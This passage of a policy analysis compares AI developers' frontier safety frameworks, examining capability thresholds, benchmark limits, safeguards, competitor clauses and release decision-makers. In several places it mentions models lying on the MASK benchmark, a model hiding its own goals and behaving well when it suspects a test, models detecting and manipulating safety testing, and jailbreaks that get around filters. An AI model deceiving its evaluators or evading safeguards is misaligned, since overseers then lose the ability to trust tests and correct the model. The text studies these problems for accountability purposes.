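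Grok 4 still did not break xAI's rules. The draft gave each threshold only as an example, written "X%", and xAI (2025) said it would choose the real ones in a later version. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI promised an update within three months but took six, and it released Grok 4 in July, before the final text existed.

It is also unclear whether the thresholds applied with the model's safeguards on or off. They could have been limits on the model's underlying capabilities, but the draft also said that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds, which suggests testing with safeguards on. If so, Grok 4's published scores don't show whether it met the thresholds, because xAI obtained them with safeguards off. AI Lab Watch notes this ambiguity in a footnote and adds that testing with safeguards on would measure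 the wrong thing, since the danger depends on how easily users can get around the safeguards. Even a threshold of exactly 30% on a public test can therefore be too vague if the framework doesn't say whether safeguards are on during the test.

Another reason for caution is that, according to the draft's own reference scores, existing AI models had already passed four of the six example thresholds when xAI published them. If the thresholds were capability limits, they would have applied to almost any competitive new model from the first day.

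The August framework replaced the capability scores with two limits on behavior. A model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. The draft had given the MASK limit only as an example. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on outside tests showing that Grok 4 was still less capable than a human professional at carrying out complete operations, but it did not say what result would count as dangerous.

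Outsiders could use these numbers to check xAI's compliance. Soon afterwards, Drew used the company's own documents to report, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, that xAI had violated the new policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. A later addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the honesty limit applied "full stop", with no exception for coding models.

Both limits were still in the version that xAI (2025) dated December 30, 2025, but not in the one that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026. The newer version says that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" and that xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". The sentence about tiers is identical to one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI's document then describes its tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss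 of control, while xAI's doesn't describe any. xAI still reports benchmark results, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on VCT and WMDP. But readers no longer have published limits to compare the results with, so a report like Drew's would be much harder to write.

### The case against numbers

There are good reasons to avoid fixed scores. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A company with a threshold of 50% would have gone from well below it to well above it in three months, even though its models might still have been unable to attack a well-defended target.

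A developer can also choose a convenient test or train for it. Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK, within the limit of 50%. According to its model card, adding an instruction to be honest to the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before a user's message) sharply reduced deception. That may be a useful safeguard, but it also means that a sentence of instructions can change whether a model meets the limit. AI Lab Watch objects that a low score on MASK becomes less meaningful the more a developer optimizes for it.

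The most serious problem is that a precise proxy can fail to measure the danger. xAI's criterion for the risk of losing control of a model was MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. AI Lab Watch argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with whether a model would pursue its own goals, and that a model hiding such goals would behave well whenever it suspected a test. The limit is also easier to meet than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%, with the rest counted as neither.

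The 1-in-20 limit has a similar weakness. xAI didn't say whether the limit covered jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. An average over a fixed set of questions is little evidence of safety if one jailbreak works every time.

These objections show that a fixed score is a poor way to establish that a model is safe, but they don't justify leaving the whole decision to the developer's judgment. xAI's honesty limit was a bad measure of risk, yet it exposed an apparent breach within weeks. Better-designed but vaguer thresholds haven't made such quick detection possible.

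### The "cannot rule out" rule

A framework that relies on judgment can still shift the burden of proof. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence shows that it hasn't. If tests leave a 30% chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon, a developer following this rule would not release it without further safeguards, whereas one that acts only on a positive finding would.

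The rule uses benchmarks to clear weak models, which they can do. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template with blanks for the scores, for example, counts a model as below the thresholds only if it scores under every one of them, and recommends setting them well below the level of human experts. A model with a high score may still be safe, but this test can't clear it. If the benchmark saturates, it can't clear any model, and the developer has to find a harder test or apply the safeguards. Choosing an easy benchmark no longer helps the developer, because models exceed the limit sooner.

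Outsiders should also find it easier to agree on whether the evidence rules out that a model has crossed the line. The ten outsiders who split six to four on whether the model had crossed it would probably split less evenly on this question, because some of the four were unsure. If nine of them said the evidence did not rule this out, 36 of the 45 pairs would agree, or 80% instead of 47%.

Companies have applied versions of the rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the company use its lower standard of safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 has no such condition, and calls for the company to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that, "out of an abundance of caution", the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out"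 that they had. It does not commit OpenAI to doing so again.

Under the rule, someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A developer under commercial pressure can lower its standard for ruling out a threshold, just as it can stretch the word "substantially". The rule also does little if the threshold describes a capability so extreme that the developer can rule it out for every model it expects to build.

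## Thresholds too distant to cost anything

A company can keep a precise promise without changing what it does if none of its models will reach the threshold while the promise is in force. For example, a developer might promise to stop all training once a model can run a company of 1,000 employees without human help. Outsiders could easily agree on whether a model can do that, and the required response is drastic. But if the developer's best model can barely run a small shop, and the developer rewrites its framework every year, the promise will probably never stop any training.

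### The expected cost of a commitment

The expected cost of a commitment is the chance that a model crosses the threshold while the commitment is in force, multiplied by the extra cost of the required response. This extra cost excludes safeguards that the company would have built anyway. In the following example, with invented numbers, a company expects its framework to stay in force for 18 months.

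| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Required response | New misuse filters | Six-month halt in development |
| Chance of crossing within 18 months | 60% | 2% |
| Cost of the response | $200 million | $3 billion |
| Expected cost | $120 million | $60 million |

The halt costs the company half as much in expectation, even though it sounds like the stronger commitment. If there is also an even chance that the company will amend the higher threshold before a model reaches it, the expected cost of the halt falls to $30 million.

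A distant threshold is also a poor signal. In the earlier example of a precise promise to pause, the insincere company faced an expected penalty of 54 units, more than the 20 units of goodwill it stood to gain. If there is only a 2% chance that a model will ever reach the threshold, the expected penalty falls to about 1 unit, so the insincere company makes the promise too.

It is hard for outsiders to estimate how much a safety response disrupts a company's work, but OpenAI has published some figures. In August 2026, after a security incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. A restriction on one model can be less disruptive than it looks. According to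 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the week after new restrictions, but work on other models took up about 85% of what was freed. A company that halted all development could not reassign its computing power this way.

### OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement at fully automated AI research. A model crosses it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. A model also crosses it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator. Its example is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Once a model crosses the threshold,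 OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, argues that both indicators come too late. By the time the leading indicator applies, a model already does AI research better than the best humans. According to the post, the lagging indicator allows roughly three years' worth of progress before OpenAI has to stop.

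To get that figure, the post takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace rises to five times normal and stays there. Six months at five times the 2024 pace is 30 months of progress, or two and a half years. The post doesn't explain the other six months, but they could come from the period when the pace is still rising. If the pace rose steadily from normal to fivefold over two months, it would average three times normal and add six months of progress.

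The result depends heavily on the meaning of "several". The post calls six months a charitable reading, but a shorter period would be more favorable to OpenAI. Three months would give 15 months of progress rather than 30. In the six-month case, six of the 30 months of progress would have happened without acceleration, so the extra progress is two years. Still, at four weeks per generation, OpenAI could produce three generations of models in even three months, before the lagging indicator requires a halt.

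OpenAI could reply that the leading indicator would apply first, since a model that speeds up research fivefold is probably a superhuman researcher. That may well be true, but the framework has no test for "superhuman", so OpenAI would have to judge that for itself. The post also objects that no outside body evaluated this category for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

Measuring a fivefold speed-up is difficult too. The framework doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. To illustrate the uncertainty, the post cites an estimate of how long developers take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of the same capability, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that is the normal pace, and OpenAI found that halving now took two months, the speed-up could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 7.2-fold. The result also depends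 on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had accelerated on three of four metrics of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on the fourth. A threshold that nobody can measure may constrain a company as little as a distant one, because the company can say that the evidence is unclear.

The post contrasts OpenAI's threshold, which requires a fivefold increase in the pace of progress, with Anthropic's, which requires only a doubling. A company whose models had tripled the pace would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

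The post proposes instead that OpenAI halt when METR's "time horizon" passes two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The post estimates that this threshold would leave roughly two years to prepare, with the horizon doubling about every 3.5 months. That estimate looks too long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at 16 hours or more. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, which is between four and five doublings away, or about 15 months. The two-year estimate fits only if the two months count all 24 hours of every day. METR also described 16 hours as close to the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, so applying the proposed threshold would require new tests.

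One commenter on the post wanted an immediate pause. Someone replied that this would be ideal but that a red line in the future is more politically acceptable. That is probably right, which makes a company's willingness to accept a distant red line weak evidence of its intentions.

### How near the threshold is

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reported that Astra had not reached even the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

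Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. Both findings can be true, because the agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Still, it isn't obvious that an intern that can do several days' work is far from being a mid-career assistant.

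OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision, so it might not meet the Critical description, but the target makes it hard to dismiss the threshold as remote. OpenAI may change the wording before then. In 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it is now working on a revision.

The burden of the response is also unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. A halt "until we have specified" the safeguards could therefore last a year or end as soon as someone finishes a document describing them.

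The High threshold is nearer, but reaching it may require almost nothing new of OpenAI. The only safeguards the framework lists for High self-improvement are security controls, which it also lists for High capability in biology. OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology. If a similar model also became High in self-improvement, the framework would require no additional safeguards.

### Severity floors and the levels OpenAI removed

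Many frameworks cover only harms above a certain size, which can make a threshold harder to reach. The Preparedness Framework, for example, sets its minimum at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a model that could help someone kill 200 people falls below it. OpenAI says it set the minimum high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

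OpenAI's legal-compliance document sets a much lower floor, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But the thresholds are no closer, because OpenAI describes the document's upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons in almost the same words as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Readers therefore need to compare the capability descriptions to judge whether a company with a lower floor will act sooner.

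The floor has more effect on which risks a framework covers. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, partly because those risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The compliance document covers "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

OpenAI also removed its two lowest risk levels, "low" and "medium", in 2025 to concentrate on High and Critical, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a simplification to two thresholds, each with specific commitments. According to the framework's change log, the lower levels had no operational role in the work.

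If the levels below High required no response, removing them relieved OpenAI of little. But outsiders lost a simple public sign that a model was approaching High. Test scores can replace that sign only if OpenAI publishes them alongside the scores that would cause concern.

### Developers behind the frontier

A developer whose models trail the leaders can promise a drastic response to crossing a threshold and probably won't have to carry it out, at least for a while. How long depends partly on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's biology threshold compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a trailing developer that adopted this threshold would eventually cross it. If the comparison were instead with whatever is already available, the developer might never cross the threshold, because another company would usually have released a more capable model first.

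Exceptions for competitors' behavior raise a similar problem. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The LessWrong post calls this an escape hatch. To use it, OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The exception may rarely apply to a leading company, but the same clause could apply to most of a trailing developer's releases.

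Outsiders can use leading developers' threshold determinations to estimate when a trailing developer's promises will start to constrain it. If a developer is a year behind OpenAI in biology and uses the same threshold, it should expect to cross within a year, because OpenAI has already crossed. If its framework still treats High capability as a distant prospect, the developer is either careless or not serious about the framework.

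### Telling foresight from an empty promise

Thresholds are better set early because once a model is close to one, the developer knows how much a response would cost and has an incentive to define the threshold so that the model falls below it. In 2026, OpenAI described its original 2023 framework as a guide written "well before models approached" the capabilities in its thresholds so that the company could plan what to do. OpenAI (2023) had listed forecasting risks among the framework's purposes. Models do sometimes reach distant thresholds. OpenAI had no model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in April 2025, and Astra reached that level in 2026.

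A threshold that places little burden on a developer today may still bind it later. But a developer that expects to reach the threshold should be preparing for it, and outsiders can see some of that preparation. OpenAI's two remaining Critical thresholds are useful to compare because the same company wrote both and Astra has reached neither.

| Sign of foresight | Biology, Critical | Self-improvement, Critical |
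|---|---|---|
| An intermediate level with its own duties | High requires security controls and misuse safeguards | High lists only security controls, which High in biology already requires |
| Early-warning tests | Four tests of biological design, with scores that would indicate Critical | Five tests of research skill, with High as the reference point |
| A published estimate of distance | Astra's scores on the four tests | A target date for a supervised automated researcher |
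| Work before the crossing | Threat scenarios, an expert workshop and a list of possible safeguards | A general duty to start on safeguards when a crossing looks likely |

The biology column looks more like foresight. In one test, a model must predict which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly. OpenAI's preliminary warning score is 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. In another, on how coronaviruses enter cells, the preliminary warning score is 0.75 and Astra scored 0.45. Outsiders can see roughly how much room is left, and can object if OpenAI later raises the warning scores. They can't yet track a long trend, because OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests with three new ones, though it published results for the retired tests one last time.

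The self-improvement tests are serious too. In one, Astra had to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It solved 78%, which OpenAI says is below its warning score for High. OpenAI expects skill at this kind of debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability. But a test built to detect a good assistant may be of little use in predicting when a model will become a superhuman scientist.

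Published dates are useful because outsiders can later check whether they were right. But OpenAI's March 2028 date is for a research goal, so outsiders have to guess how that goal relates to the threshold. A forecast for the threshold itself, such as a 30% chance of crossing it by the end of 2027, would give them the probability they need to estimate the threshold's expected cost and a way to check the company's judgment later.

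Duties that apply before a threshold is crossed are the strongest of these signs, because they make a company commit resources while the threshold is still ahead. For biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders and began developing four scenarios for attacks at the Critical level. The general rule in its framework is weaker. OpenAI will "start to work on" safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but OpenAI decides what counts as likely and only has to start the work. It could make its self-improvement threshold more credible by writing the missing Critical safeguards now, before a halt depends on them.

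## Pre-specified safeguards versus "appropriate mitigations"

If a framework describes the required response before a model crosses the threshold, outsiders can later compare what the company did with what it promised. They can check some kinds of response more fully than others. The wording in the table is invented, but real frameworks contain something close to each kind.

| Required response | Example | What would show non-compliance |
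|---|---|---|
| Named measures | "Two people must approve any access to the model weights" | One person got access alone |
| A performance standard, met by any means | "No jailbreak may reliably unlock help with weapons" | A jailbreak that does |
| A duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk | "Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | The company skipped the assessment, or released a model after finding its safeguards insufficient |
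| A duty to consider action | "We will consider further safeguards" | Nobody considered any |

Named measures leave the least room for argument, but outsiders often can't see whether a company has implemented them. Outsiders may catch a breach of a performance standard sooner, because anyone with an account can test whether a jailbreak works.

A breach of the duty to sufficiently minimize risk is much harder to show. If a researcher gets part of a nerve agent recipe out of a model, the company can reply that the remaining risk was small enough. Even a real attack wouldn't prove a breach, since the company may have correctly judged that the risk was small and been unlucky. Outsiders can mostly check only whether the company followed its procedure, such as writing the assessment it had promised. If the framework only requires the company to consider action, holding a meeting about it is enough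 to comply.

A promise near the top of the table doesn't necessarily make a model safer. A company that promised "a filter" would keep that promise even if its filter caught only 5% of dangerous requests.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, stopped prescribing specific safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and instead set the overall standard they had to meet. Models on general release had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model. For internal use and trusted users, a combination of access controls and monitoring was enough. A separate security standard covered theft of the model weights.

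At the same time, Anthropic published detailed but "non-binding" descriptions of the safeguards it planned. They included filters that would screen prompts and answers in real time, a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and fake model weights to catch intruders. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to the standard, but not to these specific safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, on May 22, 2025. The company had not determined that the model needed the higher standard, but its policy then followed a version of the "cannot rule out" rule, so uncertainty was enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower ASL-2 standard. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the ASL-3 measures included a filter and a limit on outbound traffic. The traffic limit makes it harder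 for a thief to copy all the weights out of Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company began this work before any of its models required it. All this is fairly good evidence that the policy was binding on misuse. Filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, and Anthropic accepted those drawbacks without having established that Opus 4 was dangerous. The security measures are weaker evidence, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect its weights anyway.

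On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly said it did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, and that large numbers of dangerous users were more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard at release. A company can meet a performance standard by redefining the attacker instead of improving its defenses, so outsiders also need to compare versions of that definition.

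Version 3.4, the current text, keeps ASL-3 as a minimum for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" these protections, including filters at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI filters trained on written rules about what to block. Anthropic can replace the filters, but if a test showed that the new ones were easier to get around, it would have broken this commitment.

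At higher thresholds, Anthropic promises less than it thinks the industry needs. For novel weapons, it commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses, but it recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to reliably jailbreak the model or misuse stolen weights. For automated AI research, Anthropic plans to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. That would be a demanding performance standard with a clear comparison, but the plan draws partly on a separate roadmap whose goals Anthropic says are "not hard commitments", so missing the target might not count as a breach.

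Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to keep its practice in line with its description of any safeguard in a risk report, or to report noteworthy deviations. An outsider who found an unreported noteworthy deviation could point to a breach.

### OpenAI's "High" standard

OpenAI's framework requires misuse safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a model with High capability in biology. An appendix gives examples, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and verifying their identities. For models that might act against their developers' wishes, it suggests requiring human approval of an AI agent's actions and logging those actions in a database that nobody can edit. But OpenAI says these lists are not definitive, so it could omit every example and still comply if it reduced the risk enough in another way.

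The procedure for choosing safeguards is more specific. Staff identify the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards for each. For every safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold". These amount to performance standards, but the framework doesn't state any of the thresholds or require OpenAI to publish them. For example, the appendix suggests measuring how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but sets no maximum time.

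OpenAI said the 2025 version of its framework had "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and found it unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Both descriptions are fair, since the framework specifies the steps in some detail but not the result that counts as a pass.

For security, OpenAI comes closer to naming specific measures. It says "we will require" certain practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock and regular third-party audits. The easiest item for outsiders to check is a public summary of audit findings, although OpenAI promises it only "periodically". Other items are too general to check, such as embracing "Zero Trust principles", which means treating no user or device as trusted by default. OpenAI also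 has some room to argue that the list isn't fixed, because the introduction to the appendix describes its contents as illustrative.

These provisions may not survive OpenAI's revision of the framework. In September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the risk is acceptable. If the new framework required OpenAI to publish each document before training continued, a missing document would be an obvious breach.

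### Google DeepMind's mitigation plans

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, lists "proactive mitigation plans" among the core components of such frameworks, but it allows the company to choose the specific safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. Staff then develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. The company releases the model only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Releasing a model without that review would be a breach, but no acceptable level of risk is stated, so outsiders have no standard against which to challenge the body's judgment.

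For security, Google DeepMind recommends a level for each critical threshold, based on a scale from the research organization RAND. For biology and cyberattacks, the level is "2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But a model below the recommended level can still pass if the company judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. An outsider therefore couldn't prove a breach just by showing that a model was below level 2+.

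Some of the disclosure provisions are weaker still. If a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments and "may also consider" telling other organizations. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new version better overall than its predecessor but still reliant on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

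### What a literal reading finds

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) are more critical of OpenAI's text in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate stops cars altogether.

Coggins and colleagues used a version of the theory that sorts these effects into six kinds. An object can request or demand an action, encourage or discourage it, refuse it, or allow it. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because people can't work around them. They applied these terms to what the framework says about OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks in the framework with 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository,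 a catalog of AI risks from the research literature.

They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories and some research in three more. It only allows evaluation in the other 18, and demands it in none of the 24. They concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the CEO to release more dangerous ones. Their tables use "refuse" only for a rule that stops the Safety Advisory Group from blocking leadership's decisions.

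The finding that the framework demands nothing depends heavily on the premise, stressed by Coggins and colleagues, that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and cannot force anyone to do anything. The same is true of any contract or statute, and it would be true of the framework even if OpenAI promised in it to obey a named outside auditor. Since no written policy could pass this test, it can't be used to distinguish a binding framework from a reputational one.

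Their evidence is also selective. The tables quote passages on roles and procedures but omit the ones that most resemble demands, namely the safeguards that OpenAI says it will "require" at each threshold and its list of required security practices. "Encourages" also seems too strong for Medium capabilities. OpenAI dropped that level because it had no operational role, which is closer to allowing a release than to encouraging one.

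Whether people can work around a rule also depends on the institutions behind it. A law such as California's SB 53 can add a fine for violating a written commitment without changing its wording, and staff may treat a commitment as a rule even without a law. This is consistent with the theory, in which institutional legitimacy is one of the conditions that shape an object's effects. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation.

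Still, a literal reading is useful for finding the least a company could do without breaking its word, though less useful for predicting what it will do. The finding that leadership can overrule its safety advisers, for example, doesn't depend on the point about PDFs, because OpenAI's framework states it explicitly.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Many safeguards lose some of their value if a competitor doesn't use them. If a rival has released a model that is just as good at helping with weapons and has no filters, someone whom OpenAI's filters stop can use that model instead. All three companies let this affect what they require of themselves, but under different conditions.

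| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can justify weaker protection | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Similar public models with weaker safeguards or security | High industry-wide risk to which Anthropic's models add relatively little |
| Duty to tell the public | Yes | None specific to these comparisons | Yes, in a risk report |
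| Remaining minimum | More protective than the rival | None stated | ASL-3 protections at the weapons thresholds |

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause applies only if the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. OpenAI must also avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, make a public acknowledgment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to support that last claim.

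Outsiders could easily notice a missing acknowledgment if they knew that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. They could also partly check the comparison with the rival. But a minimum set by a rival's safeguards can be very low. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could cut its rate to 50% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The weaker the rival's filters are, the easier it is to argue that loosening OpenAI's would add little risk. If several companies reason this way, each can be right that its own contribution is small while the total risk grows.

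The Safety Advisory Group could also bypass the three conditions, because it ordinarily considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other things, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because rivals have released risky models, without saying that it has used the marginal-risk clause. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly would be much stronger if it covered these judgments too.

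Google DeepMind includes competitors' models in its ordinary assessment from the start. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It doesn't promise to announce when this reasoning has affected a decision, or to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the weakest competitor.

Anthropic removed the competitor clause of version 2.2, but competitors now affect more of its policy. It no longer commits to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. When it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must explain in a risk report how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report also needs approval from more than the executives who normally sign it.

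Competitors' behavior can also raise Anthropic's requirements. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, it must delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must match their overall level of risk reduction or delay. These are serious commitments, but they apply only when Anthropic finds the evidence strong enough, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information.

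### Keeping flexibility without losing the constraint

Developers don't yet know which safeguards will work, which is a good reason not to fix them in advance. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic suggested that a small model such as Claude 3 Haiku could scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had promised to use those two models, it would now have to run outdated monitors or break that promise. A fixed list can also make staff work on the listed items when a newer safeguard would reduce the risk more.

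Anthropic ran into this problem with its first policy, which required evaluations every three months. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late to improve the tests. It found that this and a few other shortfalls had posed minimal risk, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. For future safeguards, Anthropic now considers lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

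But these are arguments against fixing the method, and a company can leave the method open while fixing the result. Anthropic's promise to keep its filters at least as robust as the original ones does this. The company could make the promise easier to check by also naming the test. For example, it could commit to the following:

> Before release, 20 experienced testers from outside the company will each spend 100 hours trying to jailbreak the model. If any of them finds a single method that gets useful answers to eight of ten restricted weapons questions, we will not release the model until we have fixed the problem and a new group has repeated the test.

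This commitment doesn't mention filters, monitoring or any particular model, so the company could replace all of its safeguards without amending it. Outsiders would still know exactly what counted as a failure. The company could be wrong about the risk, but it couldn't call its safeguards sufficient after they failed the test.

A named test can become outdated too. OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on models with their safeguards in place, an approach it called "flawed", and began assessing each safeguard separately. A framework can allow for such changes by requiring the company to publish results on both the old and new tests before switching. If a model fails the old test and passes the new one, outsiders can ask whether the new test is better or just easier.

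The approach works less well for models that might deceive their developers, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, as Anthropic warns. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a safety argument good enough, which is a problem for a policy that relies on such arguments. A company can still commit to some minimum measures, such as keeping complete logs of what AI agents do in its training systems, and then make the broader argument in public.

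## Named decision-makers and the power to refuse

Someone at the company has to judge whether the safeguards a framework requires are good enough. Outsiders can rarely make that judgment themselves, but they can often find out who makes it and whether anyone else can refuse to accept it.

If a company promises only that "we will determine" whether a model is safe to release, and the model then helps someone carry out an attack, each executive can claim to have assumed that another had checked the evidence. If the framework names the officer who must approve the release, directors, journalists and courts know whom to question. The officer therefore has a reason to ask for the evidence in writing and keep a record of the decision. A company can also choose someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch and give them the power to refuse it. Frameworks usually name a post rather than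 a person, which is enough if the company keeps the post filled and outsiders can learn who holds it.

### Five roles in a release decision

Assessors test a model and write up the evidence. Advisers recommend what to do, and a decision-maker chooses. Someone with a veto can stop a release that the decision-maker wants. An overseer reviews decisions, often afterwards, and can correct them.

If a decision-maker can overrule an adviser and release a model without breaking the framework, the adviser has no veto. Advice is easy to mistake for a veto because a respected adviser may get their way for years before the decision-maker disagrees.

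| Role | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Staff, who report on capabilities and safeguards | Internal experts, who draft a risk report |
| Recommend | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body, but staff comment on the draft |
| Decide | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Veto | Nobody | Responsible Scaling Officer, by implication; board and Long-Term Benefit Trust in one case |
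| Oversee | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |

### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

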